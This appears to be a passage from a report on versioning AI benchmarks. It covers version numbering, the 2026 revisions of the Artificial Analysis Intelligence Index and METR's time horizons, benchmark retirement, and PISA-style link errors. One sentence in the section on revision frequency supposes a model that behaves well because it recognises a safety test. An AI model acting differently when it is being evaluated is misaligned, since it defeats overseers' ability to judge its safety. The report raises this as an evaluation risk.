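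A result also needs its own date. If a new version of a method takes effect on 1 September, an assessor who tested a model in August and reported the score in September has to say which version applied. The effective date determines this only if the body specifies whether it refers to the day of testing or of publication.

### Major, minor and patch

Software developers often number releases with three figures, such as 4.1.2. They raise the first figure for a major release, the second for a minor one and the third for a patch. A major release is one that may stop other people's programs from working. For an assessment method, it is more useful to ask whether a reader can still compare an old result with a new one.

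| Level | Example | Comparing old results with new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 4.1.2 to 5.0.0 | Not directly |
| Minor | 4.1.2 to 4.2.0 | On stated terms: for the parts both versions share, or after the body rescores the old answers and publishes the differences |
| Patch | 4.1.2 to 4.1.3 | Freely, because no published result changes |

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can write programs to solve the equations used in physics and engineering, has a similar policy. Adding new cases creates a minor version as long as the existing cases, reference answers and thresholds stay the same. Changing any reference answer or threshold creates a major version, and the maintainers keep the previous major release so that others can reproduce its results.

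*Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a scheme closer to the one used in software. MTEB tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Its major versions contain incompatible code, and its patches fix bugs or update the documentation. This is convenient for programmers who install the test, but readers of the scores care about changes to the scores rather than code compatibility, and under this scheme a bug fix that changes the scores could be a patch.

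Both schemes treat an added test as a minor change, which is right if each test has its own score. For an index that publishes an average, it is a major change. A model that averages 70 on four tests and scores 20 on a fifth will drop to 60 when the body adds the fifth test, even though its four earlier scores have not changed.

Indexes that rate companies have another complication, because their results also change when companies do something new. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI producers on how much influence they give the people their systems affect. Its changelog separates evidence updates, which affect scores, from scheme changes, which affect comparability. A rise in a company's score after it publishes an outside audit counts as an evidence update. When the index's council makes a scheme change, such as adding an indicator,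 it has to record a plan for comparing results over time. For each version, the raters use a frozen set of coding rules and stop collecting evidence on a fixed date.

The distinction is sensible, but one of the index's own formulas shows how it can blur. When an indicator is a count, *c*, such as the number of languages a company supports, its score is

log(1 + *c*) / log(1 + *c*_ref), up to a maximum of 1.

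Here *c*_ref is the 95th percentile of the counts among the companies rated. A company that supports nine languages scores 0.77 when *c*_ref is 19. If its rivals add languages and *c*_ref rises to 39, its score drops to 0.62 even though the company has changed nothing. Mushkani prevents this by freezing *c*_ref within a version. When a new version recalculates it, the council should list the recalculation as a change of scheme, even if the formula is the same.

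### Nine versions of one index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis had nine numbered versions between January and November 2026. Its public history, in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, is more detailed than most, so it makes a good test of the scheme.

| Version | Start in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench |
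| 4.1 | 16 June | Upgraded or replaced three tests; dropped IFBench; gave more weight to agents |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Replaced the judge model for three tests; adopted a repaired edition of τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond; corrected answer keys in AA-LCR |
| 4.3 | September | Replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0, and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA |
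| 4.3.1 | September | Changed the judges that compare pairs of answers |
| 4.3.2 | September | Changed how it calculates ratings from those comparisons |
| 5.0 | October | Added HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0 and CritPt v2; dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam and the original CritPt |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded all models on CritPt v2 with more robust grading |

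At v4.0 the top models' scores fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, although no model had become worse. The old tests were saturated: the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly separate them. Artificial Analysis wanted to leave room for improvement. It also wanted to test practical work, so in GDPval-AA models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets like those professionals make. These changes clearly justified changing the first digit of the version number.

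The later version numbers are harder to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 under v4.1 in an Artificial Analysis (2026) update of 17 July. Two months later, when Artificial Analysis launched v4.3, the same model at the same setting scored 47. This 12-point fall was about half the size of the fall at v4.0, but only the second part of the version number had changed. According to the published weights, new or upgraded tests made up 50% of the index at v4.1, compared with 65% at v5.0. If a change in the first part of the version number is supposed to warn readers not to compare scores, it should have changed at v4.1, v4.2 and v4.3.

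### The patch that moved scores

Version 4.1.1 is the most instructive of the nine because it looked minor. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it a "patch release", but it made GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the only judge for three tests that three different models had judged before. Artificial Analysis chose Luna because its grades agreed well with those of human graders. The company also adopted a new edition of τ³-Banking, a test of banking customer service. The new edition fixed grading errors.

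Most models' scores changed by less than a point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points, and overall rankings remained "largely consistent". The site switched all its scores to the new version.

Under the v4.1 weights, the three tests with a new judge made up 30% of the index and τ³-Banking another 14%, so the patch changed the grading of 44% of the index. A rise of 2.7 points is also large enough to matter. Artificial Analysis had estimated a margin of error of less than 1% either way for the whole index. In mid-July, one point separated the best models of the top two companies, and two points separated the second from the third.

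Artificial Analysis got the important things right by giving the change a number and a date, regrading the models, and publishing the typical and largest effects. But because published results changed, this was a minor version and should have been numbered 4.2. A buyer who compared Muse Spark's July and August scores could otherwise have credited Meta with an improvement that came from the change in grading.

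Earlier changes of judge did not get their own version number. While v4.0 was in force, Google withdrew two models that Artificial Analysis used as judges, one for AA-Omniscience and one for GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis replaced both and listed the replacements under v4.0. A v4.0 score from January and one from May could therefore have come from different judges. By September the company was giving a change of judges its own number, v4.3.1, which is better practice.

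### Private tests and the timing of changes

With the September versions, Artificial Analysis wanted to make the index harder to game and its tasks harder and more realistic. In v4.2, tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the weight, about double their share in v4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Their share rose to 45% in v4.3.

The order of events in September shows why dates matter. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on the index under v4.2, but the two tied at 53 under v4.3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the new tests, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%. Artificial Analysis had planned these changes for v5 and brought them forward, and there is no sign that it meant to help OpenAI. But when it announced v4.2, it promised "more incremental releases" without naming the tests. If it had published a dated list of the tests it planned to add, readers could have checked for themselves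 that the changes were already planned.

Readers also need to know which version of the index a score comes from. Four versions began in September, and the public history gives only the month for each, so "scored 53 in September" doesn't identify a method. Raschka, who includes the index in an online gallery of AI models, records the date of each data pull, and the gallery's software checks the exact model and index version before updating a score. Most people who quote a score in a presentation will not be so careful, so the body should put the version next to the score wherever it publishes one.

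### Four hard cases

When a supplier silently updates the judge model, scores drift even though the rules and the label stay the same. The methodology body may not know about the update. Even ROSE's dated tags can't reveal it if the supplier keeps the model's name.

The choice of judge can make a large difference. *ROSE* compared several judges with expert graders on one set of database questions. The method agreed with the experts on 91% of answers with o3 as the judge, but on 83% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A body can watch for drift by giving the judge the same stored answers every week and checking whether its verdicts change. If they do, the body should regrade the old answers and then issue a minor version. If it no longer has those answers, the version has to be major, because the body can't link the old scores to the new ones.

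Using a judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, since the body can keep its own copy. Artificial Analysis chose a Qwen model to play the customer in one earlier test, partly so that the same model would stay available. In v4.1.1, however, it replaced a Qwen judge with GPT-5.6 Luna, which only OpenAI can keep running. The new judge is more capable, but the old one would have been easier to keep unchanged. *ROSE* requires a new judge to beat the old one on four separate measures of agreement with experts before replacing it.

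In October, Epstein found that the answer key for a question about acute rheumatic fever did not match the current guideline. Epstein corrected the key, rescored the models' stored replies and published version 1.4.1 without rerunning any model. Each model had also answered the question with the relevant rule provided. Epstein marked those answers as unmeasured, presumably because that rule was outdated.

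Correcting the answer key for one of the 137 questions in the main score can change some published scores by about 0.7 of a percentage point, so it deserves a minor version number. The rule in *PDEAgent-Bench* would make it a major version, because it alters a reference answer. That stricter rule prevents anyone from using discretion to hide an awkward change. But it would give one faulty key the same version level as a complete redesign, and readers might stop paying attention to major versions. A repair that changes no score, such as a corrected spelling, is a patch.

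Epstein's earlier version numbers don't show which changes broke comparisons. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 did, because they changed how some questions were scored, while 1.3 and 1.4 only added models. Epstein makes up for this with a table showing which versions are comparable, and a body with an awkward numbering system could do the same.

In v4.3, Artificial Analysis moved Terminal-Bench from the Terminus 2 test harness to mini-swe-agent and reduced the number of tasks from 89 to 66. A model's score could change because of the harness, the tasks or both. This is a major change for a ranking of models, which is supposed to hold everything except the model constant.

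*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) distinguishes comparisons of models, which should be run under the same conditions, from comparisons of whole agent systems, where the harness can be part of what a developer enters. When agent systems are compared, a developer's new harness makes a new entry, and the method keeps its version number. The body has to decide in advance which kind of comparison it is making.

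Changes to small settings in the test software can be just as hard to classify. Artificial Analysis used to give programs 60 seconds to finish in SciCode, a test of scientific programming. In September it raised the limit to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs had been failing, and it labelled the regraded test v1.0.1. The change corrected a mistake if the test is meant to measure only correctness, but it made the test easier if speed was also being measured. A body can settle this quickly if it has defined precisely what the test measures.

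**The body changes a weight.** This is a major change, however little work it takes, because the total now reflects a different opinion about what matters. Moving one weight from 50% to 44% was enough to reverse the order of Systems X and Y. The body should publish the old and new totals side by side for every system. This takes almost no work, because the scores on each test stay the same and anybody can recalculate the old totals exactly.

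### How to retire a method

A body sometimes has to withdraw a method. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons for doing so. Models may have reached the top of the scale or memorised the answers. The data may be so unbalanced that a model can score well by always giving the most common answer. Too many of the official answers may be wrong. The task may no longer matter, the assumptions behind it may no longer hold, or the meaning of its terms may have changed.

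Some of these faults justify only partial retirement, in which the body removes the bad questions and keeps the rest. An obsolete task usually calls for full retirement. In either case, San Joaquin and colleagues want a public report that gives the reasons and the evidence, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read past results. The maintainers should post the report wherever they originally published the test and contact important users directly.

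They illustrate this with an invented retirement notice for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The faults it lists are real. When OpenAI had people check a sample of the tasks, 68.3% failed, mostly because the instructions were too vague or the scoring could reject a correct solution. The notice is dated May 2025 and takes effect six months later. It directs users to a cleaned-up version and states that old scores are no longer valid for comparison.

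San Joaquin and colleagues chose not to set numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law. Without thresholds, there is room for self-interest, because a developer at the top of a ranking has a reason to keep a test that is no longer useful, while one at the bottom has a reason to call it obsolete. The researchers recommend an appeals process and a board of independent experts. They would also let a government institute retire a test whose authors have disappeared.

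Saturation is also a poor reason to retire some safety tests. If no model can complete any step of a simulated attack, the test can't rank the models, but it can still show when one first succeeds, so a body should keep running it until then. When models score near the maximum, the test can no longer show how dangerous they are, but a high score still rules out the claim that a model lacks the skill. The body should have a harder test ready before it withdraws the old one.

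In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that 45 of the benchmarks (80%) had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. An AI model made the first round of judgments, which three researchers then reviewed and adjusted. They used only public material, so some benchmarks may have had plans that were never published. But an unpublished plan does little for a hospital that wants to know whether a test is up to date.

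When medical guidelines change, a correct answer on a test can become wrong even though the test has stayed the same. Epstein's software automatically rechecks each question against its source, but an outdated answer still got through. A test with no maintainer will accumulate such errors, and a model that has learned the new guideline will lose marks for following it.

A method can also be retired gradually. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its index in June because the best models' scores were too close together, but continued to run it on newly released models. This extends the series of comparable scores without letting a saturated test affect the ranking.

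### Carbon credits and crash tests

Two older systems needed rules for what happens to a result when the method behind it changes. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions. A wind farm, for example, used an approved method to calculate how much carbon dioxide it had saved. Each method had a version number and a period of validity. When the mechanism's board revised a method, projects already in preparation had about eight months to register under the old version. A registered project could then keep that version for its whole crediting period, which was either ten years, or seven years with two possible renewals. At each renewal it had to adopt the latest version.

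Investors could therefore build a wind farm without worrying that a revision would wipe out their income. The same protection also kept bad methods in use. Some chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they made as a by-product. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, which gave plants a reason to produce more of it. The board tightened the method in 2011, but registered plants could go on using the old version until they renewed. The European Union solved the problem for its own market by refusing these projects' credits from May 2013.

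Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, ties each rating to the year of the test. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005. Euro NCAP tested the ageing model again in 2017 and gave it no stars. By then the requirements were much stricter and covered equipment such as automatic braking. The old result was still true for 2005, but it was a poor guide for somebody choosing between new cars in 2017. Euro NCAP now also marks ratings as expired, generally after six years.

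An AI body could borrow from both. A developer that has started a long and expensive safety assessment should be able to finish under the version it started with, as the carbon projects could. But the certificate should show its year and expire, because a seven-year certificate would remain valid through several generations of models. The HFC-23 case also suggests an exception for methods that turn out to reward dangerous behaviour. The body should be able to end the validity of such a method early, and should announce that it has this power before anybody relies on the method.

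### How often to revise

Artificial Analysis has given reasons both for delaying updates to its index and for making them sooner. In September it explained that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. It then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for v5. Since early June, four companies had come within ten points of the lead on an index that one or two companies had usually dominated. A ranking that can't separate the leading models doesn't help buyers choose among them. When developers have had months to study a test, its scores may also overstate the abilities of models from those who studied it most.

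Frequent revision makes planning harder. Suppose a hospital signed a contract in July that required its supplier to use a model with a score of at least 55. GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified with 59, but its score of 47 in September would have put the supplier in breach. Revision also makes it harder for researchers to measure how much AI improved during the year, because the index changed more than once between most of the models they want to compare.

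Lawyers and standards bodies distinguish dated references from undated ones. A contract that requires a score of 55 "on v4.1" fixes the method, but if it says only "on the Intelligence Index", the method changes whenever the index is revised. The dated reference is safer, but it can't be used for new models if nobody runs v4.1 on them. The body that publishes the index therefore has to support the old version for a while after the new one starts. Running two versions at once costs more, and a small organisation might reasonably prefer to revise less often.

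Euro NCAP announces new requirements years ahead, and since 2026 it has planned to update its tests every three years, because carmakers need that long to redesign a car. Three years is far too long for AI, where v4.0 of the index lasted five months, but a fixed schedule still works at shorter intervals. A body might revise its method every six months on dates it has announced, name the new tests in advance, and correct mistakes whenever somebody finds them. Developers would know when the rules could change, and nobody could time a revision to suit a particular launch.

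Some faults need action before the next scheduled revision. If evaluators learn in March that a model has been behaving well because it recognises a safety test, a body that keeps issuing passes until the June revision is giving false reassurance. It should suspend the test at once, even if it has no replacement, and tell users that it doesn't currently know whether the models tested are safe.

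## Comparing results across versions

However carefully a body times its revisions, users will have some results from the old version and some from the new, and will want to compare them. Suppose System A scored 60 under version 1 of a test, and a newer model, System B, scores 50 under version 2. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the ten-point drop comes from the difference between the systems and how much from the difference between the versions.

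An assessor who also runs A under version 2 can separate them. If A scores 42 there, the drop splits into two parts:

50 − 60 = (50 − 42) + (42 − 60) = 8 − 18

On the new version, B scores eight points higher than A, and A scores 18 points lower than it did on the old version. A buyer who saw only A's 60 on the old version and B's 50 on the new one would probably have picked the weaker system.

### Retesting, overlapping, linking or breaking the series

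Retesting old systems gives the cleanest comparison because every current score then comes from the same method, but it is slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a typical evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks for each model. If only the scoring has changed, an assessor can regrade the old answers, as Artificial Analysis did when it replaced its judge models.

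A body can also run both versions side by side for a while, so that each new system gets a score under both. Nobody then has to guess what B would have scored on the old version. But if the body revised the test because its questions had leaked or become too easy, B's score on the old version is a poor measure of B. An overlap works best if it starts before either happens.

Statistical linking needs less testing. If some systems have scores on both versions, or some questions appear in both, the body can estimate a formula that converts one scale to the other. The converted score is an estimate that depends on assumptions, which the body ought to publish with it.

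When a new version measures something different, or when nothing connects it to the old version, the only honest course is to declare a break in the series and tell readers not to compare results across it. Declaring a break takes almost no work, but it ends the trend, and many people will compare the numbers anyway unless the warning appears next to the numbers.

### One missing score, several answers

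Suppose a third system, C, has also taken both versions of the test. B has taken only the second.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 |
| C | 40 | 20 |
| B | not tested | 50 |

One way to estimate B's missing score is to draw a straight line through A and C. They are 22 points apart on the new version and 20 on the old one, so each new point is worth 20/22, or about 0.91, of an old one. B is eight points above A on the new version, so its estimated old score is 60 + 8 × 20/22, or about 67.

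Another way is to multiply B's new score by the ratio of A's old score to its new one. That ratio is 60/42, or about 1.43, which gives B an old score of about 71. Using C's ratio of 2 instead gives 100.

| Method | Estimate for B | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through A and C | 67 | The relation is a straight line and continues above A |
| A's ratio | 71 | The new version cuts every score by 30%, as it did A's |
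| C's ratio | 100 | The new version cuts every score by 50%, as it did C's |

The two ratios can't both be right, and using any single ratio looks doubtful because A lost 30% of its score while C lost half. In points, the losses were much closer, at 18 and 20. The revision seems to have lowered all the scores by a similar amount, which is why the line looks more sensible than either ratio. Simply adding back the average loss of 19 points gives B a score of 69.

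The line also converts a score of 100 on the new version to about 113 on the old one, which is impossible if the old test stops at 100, so the true relation must curve somewhere. One standard fix is to draw the line through the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of through the scores themselves. (A score of 60% means odds of 60 to 40.) Converted scores then stay between 0 and 100, and B's is about 66.

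Chance variation in A's score also affects the estimate for B. If A had scored 44 on the new version instead of 42, the line would put B at 65, and if A had scored 40, it would put B at 70. Assessors can't check the line against the data either, because a straight line fits any two points. A third system with scores on both versions would provide a check, ideally one that scored higher than B. But assessors mostly want to convert the scores of the newest and best models, and older systems are unlikely to have scored higher than those, so converting those scores nearly always means extending the line past the last measured point.

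B's lead over A is more certain than any of these estimates. B scored higher than A on the new version, so any formula that converts higher new scores into higher old scores will also put B ahead. A body with only two linking systems could reasonably publish the ranking without the converted score.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress and reported in detail how the revision had changed the results. To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert. Where it can, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages their successful times. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

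*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

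The result depends on which tasks are in the collection. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Adding or removing a few tasks of either kind would change its time horizon, even though all of them are about the same length.

METR made two large changes in version 1.1. First, it revised the task collection, which grew from 170 tasks to 228 after METR added 73 and removed 15. It also updated 53 tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, or that needed a new estimate of how long they take humans. The 102 unchanged tasks make up 60% of the old collection and 45% of the new one. Second, METR moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

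The main benefit was more precision on difficult tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval is still wide, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon under the old version. It gave both figures for seven of them.

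| Model | Old estimate, minutes | New estimate, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

(These are the January figures. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March.)

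METR stresses that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are too wide to be a good test of whether the revision mattered. As METR explains, they show how much an estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share many tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes with the revision, and a reader who found the two figures in separate articles could easily have taken the rise for progress.

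### A faster trend from the same models

Estimated horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

METR describes the first change as progress that is "20% more rapid". The doubling time fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131, but that makes growth about 26% faster, because 165 divided by 131 is 1.26. Over a year, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 4.6, and one of 131 days multiplies it by about 6.9.

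The difference in doubling time is large enough to change a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, started from a best measured horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In a year, five hours grows to about 23 if it doubles every 165 days, and to about 35 if it doubles every 131 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year* converted a doubling time of about three and a half months to tenfold growth a year, and warned that METR's choice of tasks might be responsible. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 17-fold growth a year.

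The long-run trend hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days under both versions. However, METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it had to calculate the second figure by combining their old estimates, unadjusted, with the new estimates for later models. This assumes that the early models would have scored the same on the new tasks, although the estimated horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell by more than a third. If the early models' horizons had fallen as well, the combined trend would also have become faster.

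The error is probably small, because the trend covers such a wide range. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, argues that the slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But two trend lines that share their first three points tend to agree, so the match at 196 days is weak evidence that the revision did not change the long-run trend.

### Was it the tasks or the software?

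A model's horizon could have changed because of the new tasks, the new software or chance. METR tested the software separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 moved by 7% or less, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts and tools happened to suit them.

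METR also ran three of these models on the new tasks with both software systems. Together, the two checks cover every combination of tasks and software.

| Model (minutes) | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

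The new software shortened o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and lengthened it by three on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks lengthened it by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 with the new. The size of each effect therefore depends on which change is made first, and some of the difference is surely chance. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but the software change alone shortened GPT-4o's horizon by about a third.

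When an assessor changes two things at once, a before-and-after comparison can't show which one mattered. Running even three models through all four combinations of old and new gives a rough answer. This design is the best feature of METR's bridge study, and other assessors could easily imitate it. It would have suited Artificial Analysis's move to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which changed both the harness and the tasks.

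### How METR chose its tasks

METR explains the faster trend by saying that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls this a natural result of updating its task pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, an existing collection of software tasks. They were not in the original study but had since passed METR's quality checks, so their selection depended partly on which tasks were ready.

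A four-hour time horizon applies to a particular kind of task, which METR has never defined precisely. When METR applied its method to tasks in which a model has to use a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Smaller, less obvious changes in the mix of tasks can also shift the trend, and readers can't tell whether a new version samples the intended tasks better or samples slightly different ones.

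METR still considers the new collection an improvement worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". This is reasonable, since the old collection had too few long tasks to measure the latest models. A written definition, such as fixed shares for each type and length of task, would let METR show next time that the new tasks match the old ones. METR has published the data for both versions, so outsiders can recalculate the trend on the 102 unchanged tasks alone.

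The comparison between versions was also incomplete because METR left out 19 of the 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and the rest had been too far behind the leading models of their day to affect the trend. METR did run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using the old software, before OpenAI withdrew them.

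### How PISA links one round to the next

School testers have done this work for much longer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000 through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). Governments use the results to judge whether their schools are improving, so they could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the pupils. According to Mazzeo, an outside reviewer of the design, PISA's governing board decided that reliable trends should become the "overriding priority".

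The OECD links the rounds mainly through common questions. In its statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. When a question returns in a later round, the OECD keeps its difficulty at the earlier value and works out the difficulty of new questions from the returning ones. If pupils who do well on the returning questions struggle with the new ones, the OECD rates the new ones as harder instead of lowering the pupils' scores.

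Repeated questions can link results across versions of a test only if they have stayed equally difficult. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* describes how staff look for questions whose results in one country or language don't fit the general pattern. They estimate a separate difficulty for such a question in that group, provided at least 250 pupils there answered it, and drop it for that group if the results still don't fit. For mathematics, which had many new questions in 2022, they also checked that old and new questions measured the same ability. Countries' average results on the two sets had correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

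The link between rounds is uncertain even with good common questions, because a different choice of questions would give a slightly different trend. A small change in wording, a different position in the test or a change in what schools teach can make one question easier and another harder. Monseur and Berezner explain that it would not matter which questions the rounds shared in a perfect model.

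The OECD publishes a figure for this uncertainty, called the link error. To calculate it, the OECD recomputes each country's old average with the newer statistical settings and compares the result with the average it originally published. The link error is the typical size of these differences across countries. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the link errors, in PISA points, for comparisons with the 2018 round.

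| Earlier round | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | no comparison | no comparison |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | no comparison |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

For scale, a 15-year-old typically gains about 20 points in a year of school. The error in the link to reading in 2003 is much larger than in the link to 2000, so the errors do not simply grow with time. Empty cells mark declared breaks. The OECD allows comparisons only from the first round in which a subject was the main focus of the test, and publishes no estimate of the change from earlier rounds.

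The link error then enters the uncertainty of every trend. Each country's average already has a standard error, because PISA tests only a sample of pupils. The OECD squares the standard errors of the two rounds and the link error, adds the squares and takes the square root:

standard error of the change = √(SE₂₀₁₈² + SE₂₀₁₅² + link error²)

Suppose a country's reading score rose by ten points between 2015 and 2018, with a standard error of 3 in both years. Without the link error, the standard error of the change would be √(9 + 9), or 4.2. A change has to be at least about 1.96 times its standard error to be statistically significant, so the threshold would be 8.3 points and the rise would be significant. The link error of 3.93 raises the standard error to 5.8 and the threshold to 11.3 points, so the rise would not be significant. In science, where the link error was only 1.51, a ten-point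 rise would still be significant.

Testing more pupils would reduce the first two terms but not the link error, which comes from the test. Even if the country tested every pupil and its averages had no error, a change in reading would have to exceed 7.7 points to be statistically significant. AI assessors often try to gain precision by running a model more times on the same tasks, but extra runs do not reduce the link error between versions of a test either.

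The link error does not affect some comparisons. The OECD assumes that a new round may shift all scores up or down together, which leaves the gap between girls and boys unchanged. The gap between A and C in the earlier example also changed little, from 20 points on the old version to 22 on the new. The gap between two AI models' scores may therefore change less after a revision than the scores themselves, provided the revision did not favour one of the models.

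### What the link error leaves out

In 2015, the OECD moved most pupils from paper to computers, adopted a more flexible statistical model, and stopped marking unreached questions at the end of the test as wrong. It left the old published results as they were and counted the extra uncertainty in the link error. This keeps the historical record stable, but it treats the change as random noise. If the move to computers hurt one country's pupils more than another's, a single link error for all countries would understate the uncertainty in that country's results.

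In 2015 the OECD also changed how it calculates the link error. The earlier calculation focused on the choice of common questions, while the current one compares countries' averages under two sets of statistical settings, so the two measure different kinds of uncertainty. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) studies the newer approach in detail. Because a published link error depends on the method used to calculate it, a body that changes the method should announce that too.

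A link error also doesn't measure whether pupils approach the test in the same way as before. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading scores fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025, on average across 35 of its member countries. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* tests whether pupils had become less willing to concentrate for two hours. It uses the fact that PISA randomly gives some pupils the reading section in the first hour and others in the second. If fatigue explained the decline since 2018, scores should have fallen more among pupils who took reading second. In most countries the decline was, if anything, larger among those who took it first, and the OECD concluded that tiredness played no significant role.

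### What AI assessors could copy

AI assessors could start by planning how many questions each version of a test will share with the next. The school tests TIMSS and PIRLS were designed to share 60% of their questions with the following round, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*. That gave TIMSS 126 common questions in mathematics for 13- and 14-year-olds between 2007 and 2011. METR also left 60% of its old tasks unchanged, apparently without aiming for a particular share. A body that set the share in advance could choose common tasks of every length and type, instead of keeping whichever ones needed no repair.

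Contamination makes common questions harder to protect in AI testing. Each round of PISA tests a new group of teenagers, few of whom can have seen the returning questions. If new AI models have seen them, their scores rise and the statistical model overestimates their ability. The common questions therefore have to be the most closely guarded part of the test.

Assessors could also publish a link error, and METR's seven pairs of estimates are enough to calculate a rough one. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so the calculation must use the logarithm of each ratio between new and old estimates. Squaring these logarithms, averaging them and taking the square root gives a typical change of about 1.5 times, up or down. If one model's horizon under version 1.1 is 30% longer than another's under version 1.0, that is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

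A single figure would hide differences between models, though. PISA's link error is the same for weak and strong performers, but METR's results rose for every newer model and fell for both older ones. Seven models are also far fewer than the dozens of countries in PISA, and all seven come from Anthropic or OpenAI. An AI assessor should publish the individual shifts, as METR did, alongside any summary figure.

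Withdrawn models make results harder to compare across versions, a problem that school testing has to a lesser degree. The OECD can't retest the teenagers of 2003, but it doesn't need to because it kept their answers to questions it could reuse. An AI assessor with good common questions is in the same position. One that has replaced all its questions needs to run old models on the new ones, and commercial developers regularly shut old models down. The models that remain are mostly recent, so the link between versions is missing for older models, where METR saw the largest shifts. In the worked example, losing C would leave only A, and an assessor couldn't tell that a fixed loss in points fits better than a fixed ratio.

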